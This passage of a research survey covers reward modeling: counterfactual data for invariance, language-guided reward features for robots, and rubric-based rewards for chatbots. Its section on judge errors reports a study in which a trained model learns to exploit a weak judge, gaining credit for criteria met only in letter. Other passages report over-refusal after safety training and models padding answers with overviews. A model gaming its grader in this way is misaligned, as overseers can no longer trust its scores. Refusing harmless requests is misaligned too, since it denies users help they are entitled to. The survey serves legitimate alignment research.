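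The system then blurs everything outside the marked boxes and penalizes the agent if its estimate of an action's value changes. For example, if the agent values braking at 0.8 in the original image and 0.5 in the blurred one, it pays for the difference of 0.3. (The printed formula blurs the marked regions instead, contrary to the text.)

With simulated feedback, the agent needed roughly a third less experience to learn three of the five tasks. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, one of the other two tasks, adding the marks worked no better than good-or-bad judgments alone. Blurring the whole image didn't help, so the benefit came from knowing which parts to leave sharp. Another approach, which trained the agent to highlight the same regions as the person, failed on all five tasks.

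Marking took people little extra time. In 30 minutes with a driving game, they gave an average of 2,026 judgments when they added marks and 2,405 when they didn't, but the agent still learned more from the marked judgments. The trial was small, with one game and three runs per method.

Like the rule that swaps unmentioned features, this method assumes that whatever a person leaves out is irrelevant. If she forgets to mark a car in the next lane, the agent learns to drive as if that car weren't there. Blurring also can't remove an irrelevant property of a relevant object. A marked car keeps its color, so the agent may still learn to brake only for red cars. Scene editing can prevent this if color is on the list.

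### Pairs of answers for text reward models

For a chatbot's answer, rewriting by a language model can take the place of blurring regions. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) ask a language model which qualities should decide between answers to a given question, such as accuracy or relevance. The model then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these qualities. Each original and its rewrite form a training pair, with the better version marked as preferred.

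These pairs alone can't teach a reward model to ignore length, because improving one quality often changes other things. If every clearer rewrite is also longer, the data determine only the sum $w_{clear} + w_{length}$, as with the laptop and the bowl.

Srivastava and colleagues deal with this by pairing the same two answers with an unrelated question and labeling them a tie. Neither answer now addresses the question, so the difference in clarity no longer matters. The answers still differ in length, so they can tie only if $w_{length} = 0$. This method doesn't require anyone to identify length as the problem.

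For a reward difference Δ between two tied answers, the loss is

$$L_{tie} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\big], \qquad \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

This is 0.69 when the rewards are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The paper's full formula puts a minus sign in front of this term, which would encourage differences.)

The team tested the reward models on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs with known preferences. These are the accuracies for models built on Gemma-2-9B that compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

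| Training data | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Rewrites and ties | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

When the model scored each answer separately, the average rose from 79.1% to 85.5%, but RRM did better on hard chat.

reWordBench tests invariance more directly by changing the wording or adding irrelevant text without changing the meaning. The new model did best on 21 of 23 kinds of change, but much of the sensitivity to wording remained. Its accuracy was about 20% lower, in relative terms, than on RewardBench, compared with 22% lower for RRM.

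The gains carried over to choosing answers. When each reward model picked the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred the new model's choice 45% of the time and the ordinary model's 22% of the time; the rest were ties. This result matters because selecting from many answers gives a reward model more chances to favor one that is merely long or well formatted.

### Does a counterfactual change only one thing?

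Rewrites rarely change only one property, as a clean counterfactual would. Srivastava and colleagues also tried labeling an answer and its paraphrase as a tie, but found this unsatisfactory in principle because a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. If the paraphrase drops a necessary warning, the tie label trains the reward model to place no value on the warning.

The proof assumes that changing a relevant quality of an answer never changes an irrelevant one. But the method includes the unrelated questions partly because this does happen, as when making an answer clearer also makes it longer. The benchmark results are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

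Edited images have the opposite problem of changing too little. Editing a glass mug to look ceramic doesn't change how heavy or slippery it is. If the robot uses the same grip for every material, the edited images may look right, but the robot may still drop the mug.

Another approach is to let training find the irrelevant features without counterfactuals. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* does this by training a second predictor to guess people's preferences from the part of the representation meant for irrelevant features, and training the representation to make that predictor fail. But if people in the data usually chose longer answers, length helps to predict their preferences, so this training would tend to remove length from the irrelevant part, and length could end up in the part that determines the reward. The paper reports less sensitivity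 to length and flattery, so other parts of the training may prevent this. Still, a tie between a long and a short answer is more direct evidence that length is irrelevant.

### Invariances with exceptions

When people call a feature irrelevant, they often mean only that it is irrelevant in the current situation. Peng and colleagues let people make the robot ignore one color or all colors, but people could not make it ignore blue and green while still distinguishing red. An owner who says that color doesn't matter when the robot brings her a mug may later get her coffee in her roommate's red mug.

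*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to reconstruct the user's question from the answer alone. A large error suggests that the answer is off topic. Reward training then gives more weight to pairs in which people preferred the more relevant answer and less weight to pairs in which they preferred the less relevant one. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%.

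The rule fails when someone asks for something dangerous, because a refusal like "I can't help with that" contains almost no information about the question, while a harmful answer contains a lot. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the rule off whenever the preferred answer looks more off topic than the rejected one by more than a set amount. This protects refusals, but it also switches the rule off for ordinary questions where people chose a long, flattering answer that missed the point, even though the rule was supposed to discount such choices. Switching the rule off only for harmful requests would separate the two cases.

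The tie labels of Srivastava and colleagues are also wrong in some cases. Most good answers become useless when attached to an unrelated question, but instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous whatever the question, so they shouldn't be labeled a tie with a harmless answer. Safety scores still rose substantially, so probably either such pairs were too rare to do much damage or the other training pairs made up for them.

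If the exception depends on something the robot can measure, such as whether the cup is full, the builder can use the calibrated features of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues. Otherwise, it is safest to apply each invariance only in the situation where the person stated it. For example, the robot can make copies of the owner's demonstration with other mug colors for the task of fetching her a drink, but ask her again before ignoring color when it puts the mugs away.

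## Naming a robot's reward features in language

An owner can tell a robot which features matter without demonstrating anything, for example by saying that mug color doesn't matter. In recent robotics work, the owner specifies the relevant features in language, and the robot learns how much each one matters from her demonstrations or comparisons. If she says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the robot learns that the laptop matters, which it couldn't determine from seeing her move the mug along a single curved path. It would still need to learn how much she would let the mug tilt in order to keep it another ten centimeters from the laptop.

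A language model receives a person's sentence and a description of the scene, and edits the robot's list of reward features. An ordinary method such as inverse reinforcement learning then sets the features' weights. These approaches differ mainly in which edits the language model can make.

### Masking what the words leave out

The simplest way to edit what a robot sees is to remove parts of it. In language-guided abstraction, which Andi Peng and colleagues developed in two papers from 2024, a language model picks the parts of a scene that matter for the task and masks the rest. The preference-conditioned version also considers what the person wants, so two owners who give the same instruction can get different masks. Peng and colleagues later wrote that these methods reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs. But the methods train the robot to imitate, so they produce no reward that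 explains its behavior, and a person may still have to step in when the mask hides something important.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use masks to learn a reward. Their robot arm hands over a mug, and 19 numbers describe where everything is. GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks each number $j$ as relevant ($m_j = 1$) or irrelevant ($m_j = 0$). Training then adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalizes any change in the reward $r$:

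$$L_{mask} = \sum_s \sum_j (1 - m_j)\, \big|\, r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\, \big|$$

Here $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with noise between 0 and 1 added to its $j$-th number. Like the penalty that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez put on crossed-out inputs, this penalty would favor a reward that depends on the laptop rather than the bowl that always stands beside it, as long as the mask marks the bowl as irrelevant.

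In simulation, a model that received the instruction only as an extra input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero worked with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's, because the reward model can't recover information that a wrong mask deletes. A penalty leaves the number in place, so the reward model can still learn to use it from the demonstrations.

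GPT-4o's masks were often wrong, especially when the instruction was vague, such as "Stay away" or just "Table". For vague instructions, the team had GPT-5 compare the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and propose a complete command that would explain the difference.

| Instruction | Numbers marked relevant that really were | Relevant numbers that GPT-4o marked |
|---|---|---|
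| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Vague, then clarified by GPT-5 | 70.5% | 88.2% |

(The paper says that clarification improved every measure, but the last column fell slightly.)

GPT-5 could return several readings of a vague command, but it returned 1.12 on average, and in nearly a quarter of cases none was right. A builder therefore can't rely on the language model to indicate when it is unclear what a word refers to. The rewards in these tests also came from the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so results in ordinary use would probably be somewhat worse.

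When the language model attaches "stay away" to the wrong object, the robot steers around that object and ignores the right one. Nobody will notice the mistake while the two are close together. To test for it, the builder can put the laptop and the owner at opposite ends of the table, plan a path for each reading of the command, and ask the owner which one she meant. Reading the completed command back to her is quicker and probably catches most of these mistakes.

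### Adding features until the demonstrations make sense

ALGAE, a method by Peng and colleagues, starts with a single feature, the robot's distance to its goal. GPT-4o then adds one feature at a time, with code to compute it, until the robot's planned path agrees with the demonstrated path.

The team tested ALGAE on a simulated arm carrying coffee, with one feature missing at a time. The scores below are for new goal positions, on a scale where 1 is the best possible path and 0 is the worst.

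| Missing feature | ALGAE | GPT-4o lists all features at once, demonstrations set weights | GPT-4o writes features and weights | Learning from raw state | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Height above table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Cup orientation | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Distance to person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

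Learning from the raw state was no better than picking a path at random. The two middle columns are more interesting for the division of labor. With a long list of features, demonstrations set the weights no better than GPT-4o's guesses did, and for the laptop and the person they seem to have done worse. The division seems to work only when the words produce a *short* list. (With three random seeds and standard errors of up to 0.17, the smaller gaps mean little.)

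ALGAE's lead over GPT-4o's own rewards grew on a real Spot robot in a cluttered room, because GPT-4o's rewards included the robot's position relative to every object in sight. However, ALGAE can only add features, so an early guess that was wrong or too narrow stays on the list.

### One sentence, three edits

FLEX, the method from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, can also widen or remove features. It uses GPT-4o for every step. Suppose the robot measures the cup's angle and distance to a bowl, and the owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

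Neither feature covers her comment, so in the ADD step GPT-4o proposes a laptop feature, and a second query produces a Python function that computes it.

In the GENERALIZE step, GPT-4o writes the purpose behind the person's comment in at most two sentences, such as protecting devices from liquid. It then checks whether any feature should cover more objects to serve that purpose. The scene description lists each object's properties, and both the laptop and the phone are "electronic", so the laptop feature becomes a feature for all electronics.

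The MASK step uses a separate query for each feature because a single query for the whole list gave less consistent results. It masks the bowl feature because the bowl is unrelated to the comment. Masking comes last so that it applies to the features in their final form. The owner's demonstrations then set the weights.

The paper tests every combination of these edits in a small grid world and scores the results on the same scale from 0 to 1. In the kitchen version, the correction is always "Don't burn yourself on the stove." ALGAE can only add features. The "long list" method starts with every feature GPT-4o can generate and masks the irrelevant ones, and the "single prompt" method asks GPT-4o for a complete new list.

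| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Long list | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

ALGAE matches FLEX when the robot's only problem is a missing feature. When the robot already avoids the stove but should avoid everything hot, ALGAE scores 0.59. That may be little better than random, since random paths scored 0.53 to 0.62 in ALGAE's own, smaller grid worlds.

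ALGAE's result of 0.95 in the masking test suggests that one leftover feature does little harm, presumably because the demonstrations can push that feature's weight toward zero. Its 0.59 for adding and masking together is therefore hard to explain, since ALGAE also adds features well.

The three steps are less reliable individually than FLEX's scores suggest. In 105 further trials of each step, adding went wrong nine times, generalizing six times and masking four times. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six contains a wrong edit. A wrong edit doesn't always change the path, though, and the owner can correct the robot again.

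### Five corrections in a row

The arm tasks show why a wrong edit can go unnoticed. In the coffee task, the owner mistakenly tells the robot to go near a bowl, then tells it not to spill on her laptop, then to ignore the bowl. Next, a phone appears right beside the laptop. A robot with a feature for laptops but not for phones avoids both, and the owner is satisfied. When she takes the laptop away, it carries coffee over the phone.

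Two other tasks follow the same plan, one with a lit candle near paper products and the other with a bowling ball near fragile dishes. FLEX performed well after one or two corrections and continued to do so, probably because it had widened "laptop" to "electronics" before the phone appeared. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated. However, the researchers designed the sequences to require all three edits, which favors FLEX, the only method designed to make all three.

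Twelve people then typed their own corrections in a simulator, five per task. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for doing the task as they wanted (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and leaving other behavior unchanged (p = 0.047). Against the long list, only the difference in understanding was significant (p = 0.031). In a separate test, the team combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. So the method can handle corrections in people's own words. But the researchers assigned the preferences and showed participants the correct path, so participants didn't have to work out their own preferences.

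### How far a word reaches

Two of the seven grid scenarios start with the same features (goal, stove and fridge) and the same sentence about the stove. In one, the robot should only drop the fridge feature, while in the other it should also widen "stove" to "heat source". The sentence doesn't determine which is right, so GPT-4o has to rely on the scene or on its assumptions about what people usually mean.

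It is easy to generalize a feature using the wrong property. In the coffee scene, the laptop and phone are labeled both "electronic" and "metal", and the bowl is labeled "wooden". A robot that learned to avoid metal instead of electronics would pass every test with those three objects, but it would also avoid setting the cup down next to a metal spoon.

A robot that overgeneralizes therefore takes needless detours around objects the owner never mentioned. The builder can test for this by adding one object that shares only the wrong property, here the spoon, and another that shares only the right property, such as a plastic calculator. The robot can also tell the owner its plan ("I'll keep the cup away from all electronics, including your phone") and wait for a yes.

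### Code that measures something else

A feature can have the right name and still compute the wrong thing. FLEX gives GPT-4o a sample function to imitate, called `distance_to_book`. At each step, the function computes how far the hand is inside a circle with a 40-centimeter radius around the book. The value is 0 at the edge and 0.4 at the center, so this "distance" rises as the hand gets closer to the book.

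If a feature named "distance to laptop" actually increases as the robot gets closer, the wrong name does no harm while demonstrations set the weight, since they will make it negative. But the name can mislead a person who reads the result. A weight of −2 on "distance to laptop" looks like a reward for staying near the laptop, and an owner who "corrected" the sign would cause the spill she was trying to prevent.

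The sample function also averages over all matching objects. If the hand passes 10 centimeters from the laptop, the value for that step is 0.3. If the feature covers all electronics, a phone at the far end of the table lowers the average to 0.15, and four such devices lower it to 0.06, so the penalty for the same pass is a fifth as large. A weight learned from demonstrations can compensate for this in one scene, but it will be wrong when the number of devices changes.

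Builders can catch such errors by running the function on cases with known answers. A feature trace can serve as one test: as the owner moves the robot's hand away from the laptop, the value should change steadily in one direction. The builder should then move the laptop, add a second one and repeat the test. If the feature is meant to represent "never spill on any device", its value directly over the keyboard should stay the same when a phone appears elsewhere.

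### Can words set the weights too?

An owner could describe her priorities in detail and let a language model write the whole reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared this with a divided approach on pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway traffic, using Gemini 3 throughout.

In this approach, one copy of Gemini 3 plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. The two discuss what people might want, discard what the available data can't measure, and turn the rest into Python functions, each with a guessed range. The method then makes up pairs of outcomes by drawing a total for each feature from its range, so it never has to try anything out on patients or roads. The outcomes in a pair differ in at most two features. For example, one pair might compare few critical cases under a long lockdown with more cases under looser rules. The answers to these comparisons set the weights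 of a linear reward.

In one insulin test, Gemini 3 wrote a reward from a very detailed description, which a language model had produced from the true reward's code. Gemini 3's reward had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with the true one. When it instead used the same description to answer comparisons, the correlation was 0.84. Some of the gain may come from better features, since the dialogue had chosen them. In a traffic test where the true reward was just average speed, writing the reward directly scored 1.00 and using comparisons scored 0.97. Comparisons seem most useful when the reward involves a difficult trade-off.

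No people took part, and people may find made-up outcomes hard to judge, particularly if the guessed ranges include impossible ones.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for learning which news articles people prefer, with about 40 people in each condition. GPT-4 listed ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science. The method chose comparisons by information gain, GPT-4 put them into words, and a linear model tracked the weight of each feature. After five minutes of questions, the method predicted people's choices between real articles better than GPT-4 did when it both chose the questions and made the predictions. Even with the same questions, the linear model predicted better than GPT-4.

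Participants also ranked the ten features by importance, but their rankings predicted their choices poorly. This supports learning weights from choices, though the test put the rankings at a disadvantage. The researchers converted ranks into weights with a fixed formula, so participants who cared about only two features could not express that.

### Letting people name the comparison

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, also use comparisons, but let the person name the axes to compare. Someone watching two videos of a robot plating toast might write "hygiene" and "speed", then choose the better video on each. One reward model, built on Qwen 3.5 VL 4B, takes a video and the name of an axis and returns a score for that axis. Because the name is ordinary text, the model can apply what it learns about "speed" to "fast" as well.

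For the toast task, 295 pairs of videos gave 1,477 comparisons under 41 different names. Each answer took a little over half as long as an overall preference, since one viewing serves several questions. In the other three real tasks, the researchers fixed the axes beforehand. (For folding shorts, the paper contradicts itself on this.)

On the four real tasks, the method beat the next-best one by 38 percentage points on average. The number of labels probably doesn't explain the gap, because the method trained on overall preferences used the same number in every real task except folding shorts, where matching would have taken too many resources. In simulation, again with equal numbers of labels, the advantage was less consistent. For rearranging objects, the success rates were 84% and 79%, a difference within the margin of error. The gap was larger in a task with two pegs, where the training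 data had fast movements only for the left peg. The new method learned to reach the right peg in about a third less time than the one trained on overall preferences. The simulated version has a separate output for each axis and uses no language, so it tests the axes but not the naming of them.

The method does not learn how much each axis matters relative to the others. The robot's policy takes a target score for each axis, and whoever runs the robot chooses the targets. Owners with weights of (1, 2) and (4, 1) would train identical reward models and would then have to set the targets themselves. This suits someone who wants to adjust the robot from day to day, but it brings back the problem of asking people for numbers.

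### Whose preferences are these?

All but one of these methods can work well simply because the owner wants what most people want. In the dialogue of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a language model plays the stakeholder, so a real owner's unusual concern is listed only if she wrote it down beforehand. Handa and colleagues use GPT-4's ranking of the features to set how widely each weight can vary at the start, with a factor of $1.2 - 0.12i$ for feature $i$. If the numbering starts at 1, the tenth feature gets a factor of zero, and no answer could give it any weight. One participant in their comparison group, where GPT-4 asked open questions without this method, complained that the chatbot seemed to have its own "agenda".

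ALGAE's results also show this. For distance to a person, GPT-4o did as well without demonstrations as ALGAE did with them. The prompt also told GPT-4o that the cup was fragile and might slip, which strongly hinted at some of the other features.

FLEX acknowledges that its method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. When this happens, the owner keeps repeating a correction and the robot keeps doing the sensible thing. The study couldn't reveal this problem because GPT-4o would guess anyway that a full cup should be kept away from electronics. A better study would include owners who want their coffee close to the laptop, or who care more about a grandmother's wooden bowl than a phone.

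A builder can first run an easier check by deleting the owner's sentence from the prompt, or replacing it with its opposite, and comparing the new feature list with the original. If the list stays the same without her sentence, the features came from the language model's assumptions. They may still be right, but the robot should ask her about them before it learns their weights.

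## Written criteria as reward features for language models

A written criterion can serve directly as a reward feature for a chatbot, because a second language model can read an answer and decide whether it meets the criterion. A robot, by contrast, needs code to turn a criterion such as "keep away from the laptop" into a number. A list of weighted criteria is called a rubric, and the model that checks answers against it is called a judge.

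In the simplest version, the judge marks each criterion $i$ as met ($s_i = 1$) or not met ($s_i = 0$). The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. Response A meets the first and third, so it scores 7/10 = 0.7. Response B meets the second and third and scores 0.5. With equal weights, each would score 2/3.

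That difference determines what the model learns from the two answers. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If A and B are the whole group, the average is 0.6 and training favors A. With equal weights, neither answer is above average, so the model learns nothing from them.

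### From one fixed list to a rubric for every question

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) chose 13 features, such as helpfulness, factuality and readability, and had a language model score every answer on each one. They fitted the feature weights to human choices between answers, using the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward.

The method needs little data because it has so few weights. Two models fitted to separate sets of comparisons gave consistent scores once each set contained more than about 500. Conventional reward models, which learn a single score directly from the text, were much less consistent.

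The weights are also partly interpretable, though a feature's name may be misleading. One model's largest weight, +0.42, was on a feature named "fail-to-consider-context". A high score on this feature probably means that an answer does consider the context, since the better answers in the paper's examples score higher on it. The name alone would suggest that the model rewards ignoring the context.

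In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI used written criteria to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse requests. People wrote short statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language", and rules for ranking answers by which statements are true of them. If the chatbot should refuse a request, a brief apologetic refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above an answer that complies. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and these probabilities serve as features. A weighted sum of about 20 features is added to the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness.

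Nobody had to state a weight, which avoids the unreliability of stated importance. A language model wrote four answers of known rank for each prompt, and the team chose weights that minimize

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(\text{worse}) - R(\text{better})\big)$$

Suppose the helpfulness model gives 3 points to instructions for a crime and 1 to a polite refusal. The loss is 3, and it reaches zero only when the refusal scores at least 1 point higher than the instructions, so the rules have to shift the gap by 3 points. About 300 prompts per category were enough to fit the weights.

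A fixed list of criteria can't cover what a good answer to each particular question should contain, so in *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a separate rubric for each medical or scientific question. Each rubric was based on a reference answer and had 7.5 criteria on average. The model labeled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers set the weights for these labels at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They trained with GRPO on 16 answers per question. In another version, a judge model used the whole rubric to give each answer a single score from 1 to 10. This version worked somewhat better overall, but its scores don't show how much each criterion counted.

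In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew their criteria from users' instructions. Small models answered each instruction, and a larger model then wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail and rated each item's importance from 0 to 100. A judge model scored each answer on every item 25 times, and the results were averaged. Where possible, a program also checked the item, because language models are bad at tasks such as counting letters. The weighted scores determined which of two answers counted as preferred, and the chatbot was trained on those pairs.

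By 2026, researchers were using rubrics even for problems whose answers a program can check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which rubrics and automatic checks did better together than either did alone. It also describes rubrics for mathematics that penalize spurious reasoning steps, which a check of the final answer would miss.

### Do criteria beat a single learned score?

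Go and colleagues compared a feature-based model with a conventional one, using the same underlying language model and the same data for both. Each model picked the best of 16 answers, and another language model, Claude 2, rather than human judges, compared the pick with a random answer from the same set. On one dataset, the feature-based model's picks won 74% of the time and the conventional model's 59%. On the other, the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference well within the margin of error.

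The checklist study compared training on checklists with training on two leading reward models. IFEval mostly tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and InFoBench tests more open-ended requirements.

| Source of the training signal | IFEval, average | InFoBench, overall |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
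| The same judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| The judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The last two rows show that the checklist itself helped, since the judge was the same. But the paper's title is too strong, because Viswanathan and colleagues report that training with the Skywork model did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval, which tests general conversation. Checklists seem to work best when the user has already listed what she wants, while a learned score can also pick up qualities that nobody wrote down.

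Mu and colleagues compared their rules with safety data from human annotators. These are the results when researchers on the team graded answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

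The rules prevented most of the needless refusals. An early model trained on the human data had refused every harmless request in the test, because the data contained too few examples of bad refusals. But the rules let more unsafe content through. On a separate set of 790 unsafe prompts from real users, 4.0% of answers from the model trained with the rules contained unsafe content, compared with 0.2% for the model trained with human safety data. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on how harmful those answers were, which the percentages don't measure.

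Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with judges that gave each answer a single score, but not with a learned reward model. Their results are therefore better evidence about how to instruct a judge than about how rubrics compare with learned reward models.

### Criteria written by people and by models

The same study compared training on rubrics written by physicians with training on rubrics written by a model. The physicians' rubrics came from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and the team tested both approaches on 1,000 conversations held back from training.

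| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's single score | 23.9% |
| Judge's single score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics from a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics from a model with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubrics from physicians | 34.8% |

Model-written rubrics did as well as physician-written ones when the model had a good reference answer to work from. Without one, they did hardly better than a single score from a judge that was given the reference answer. Much of the expertise in a model-written rubric may therefore come from whoever wrote the reference answer.

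Weights mattered less than the example with A and B suggests. In another test, rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8%, and full rubrics scored 37.2%. Removing the pitfalls did not change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the model wrote poor pitfalls because it is hard to anticipate another model's mistakes.

### Judge errors and criteria met only in letter

A model trained against a judge can learn which false claims the judge accepts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical and scientific rubrics, with one judge grading its answers. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers on the same criteria. Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share,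 by weight, that all three stronger models rejected.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

This makes the earlier rubric results less convincing. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to grade them on HealthBench, so some of the improvement could come from learning to satisfy that judge. Their smaller gain on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, is harder to explain that way.

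The judges made three kinds of mistakes. In 36% of the mistakes, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted something that was only related to the criterion. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same. Splitting a criterion such as "recommends a dose and explains why" into two should prevent some mistakes of the first kind, though a better judge would help with all three.

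Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without a stronger judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns what the rubric requires. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the point where scores from the stronger models peaked, while the weak judge's scores kept rising.

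### What the rubric leaves out

Even a better judge can't enforce criteria that the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger models compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the more accurate judge. The three models chose the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

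The number of incorrect claims rose too, so even if these judges dislike long answers, length doesn't explain everything. The likely cause is that 90% of the weight in these model-written rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% for being correct or for leaving something out. In the physicians' criteria for HealthBench, 22.5% of the weight was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The link between this imbalance and the worse answers is only a correlation, and the team trained each model once.

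Viswanathan and colleagues found that some of their models began to write overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself, which the checklists did not rule out. The team then added a criterion to every checklist that the response must address the request directly, without unnecessary material.

### Overlapping criteria and points for easy ones

Suppose somebody adds a fourth criterion to the rubric for A and B that rewords the second, also with a weight of 3. Response A now scores 7/13 = 0.54 and B scores 8/13 = 0.62, so the ranking reverses even though nobody's preferences have changed. Weights fitted to human choices can avoid this, because the regression can divide the original 3 points between the two versions. But then neither weight alone shows how much the quality matters, which is one reason Go and colleagues warn against too much overlap between criteria.

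A sample rubric from Gunjal and colleagues has this fault. It grades answers to a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the problem too quickly is dangerous. The rubric gives 5 points for using the formula, 3 for showing the same calculation, and 5 for recommending the safe dose.

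By the printed weights, an answer that applies the formula, cites the patient's data and recommends all 780 units earns 7 of the 22 points. It earns 10 if the judge overlooks that the calculation criterion also asks for the reduced dose. An answer that gives only the correct dose earns 5. (The label weights from the experiments put the correct dose slightly ahead, unless the judge makes that mistake.)

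The dangerous answer scores well partly because points for easy criteria can make up for failing a critical one when the scores are summed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives this as a reason models learn to exploit rubrics, and considers groups of criteria that earn points only when an answer meets all of them. If the first two criteria in the A and B example formed such a group, both answers would score 0.2. Grouping makes sense for a dose and its safety limit, but it would discard useful information if the criteria were separate virtues and an answer could have some without the others.

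Other 2026 methods change the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria and weights during training in response to the model's errors. Repair and revision look more promising when a rubric omits a quality, because dropping criteria can't add a missing one.

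### Recovering criteria from people's choices

Many preference datasets record which answer people chose but not why. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) try to recover the reasons as a short list of written principles. A language model looks at one pair of answers at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.

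The language model then applies each principle to every pair, voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant. The method discards principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones. This ranking favors principles that apply to many pairs. A principle that is right on 28 pairs and wrong on 12 scores 16, so it ranks above one that applies to only ten pairs and is right on all of them.

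Findeis and colleagues tested the principles by having a language model predict people's choices with and without them. They used 65 pairs to find the principles and another 65 to test them. With the original choices, GPT-4o did about equally well either way, presumably because its default judgments already matched most of the preferences. The team therefore reversed every choice, so that the rejected answer counted as preferred. The principles then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 27% to 66%, so they had captured information from the data that was missing from the model's default judgments. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles.

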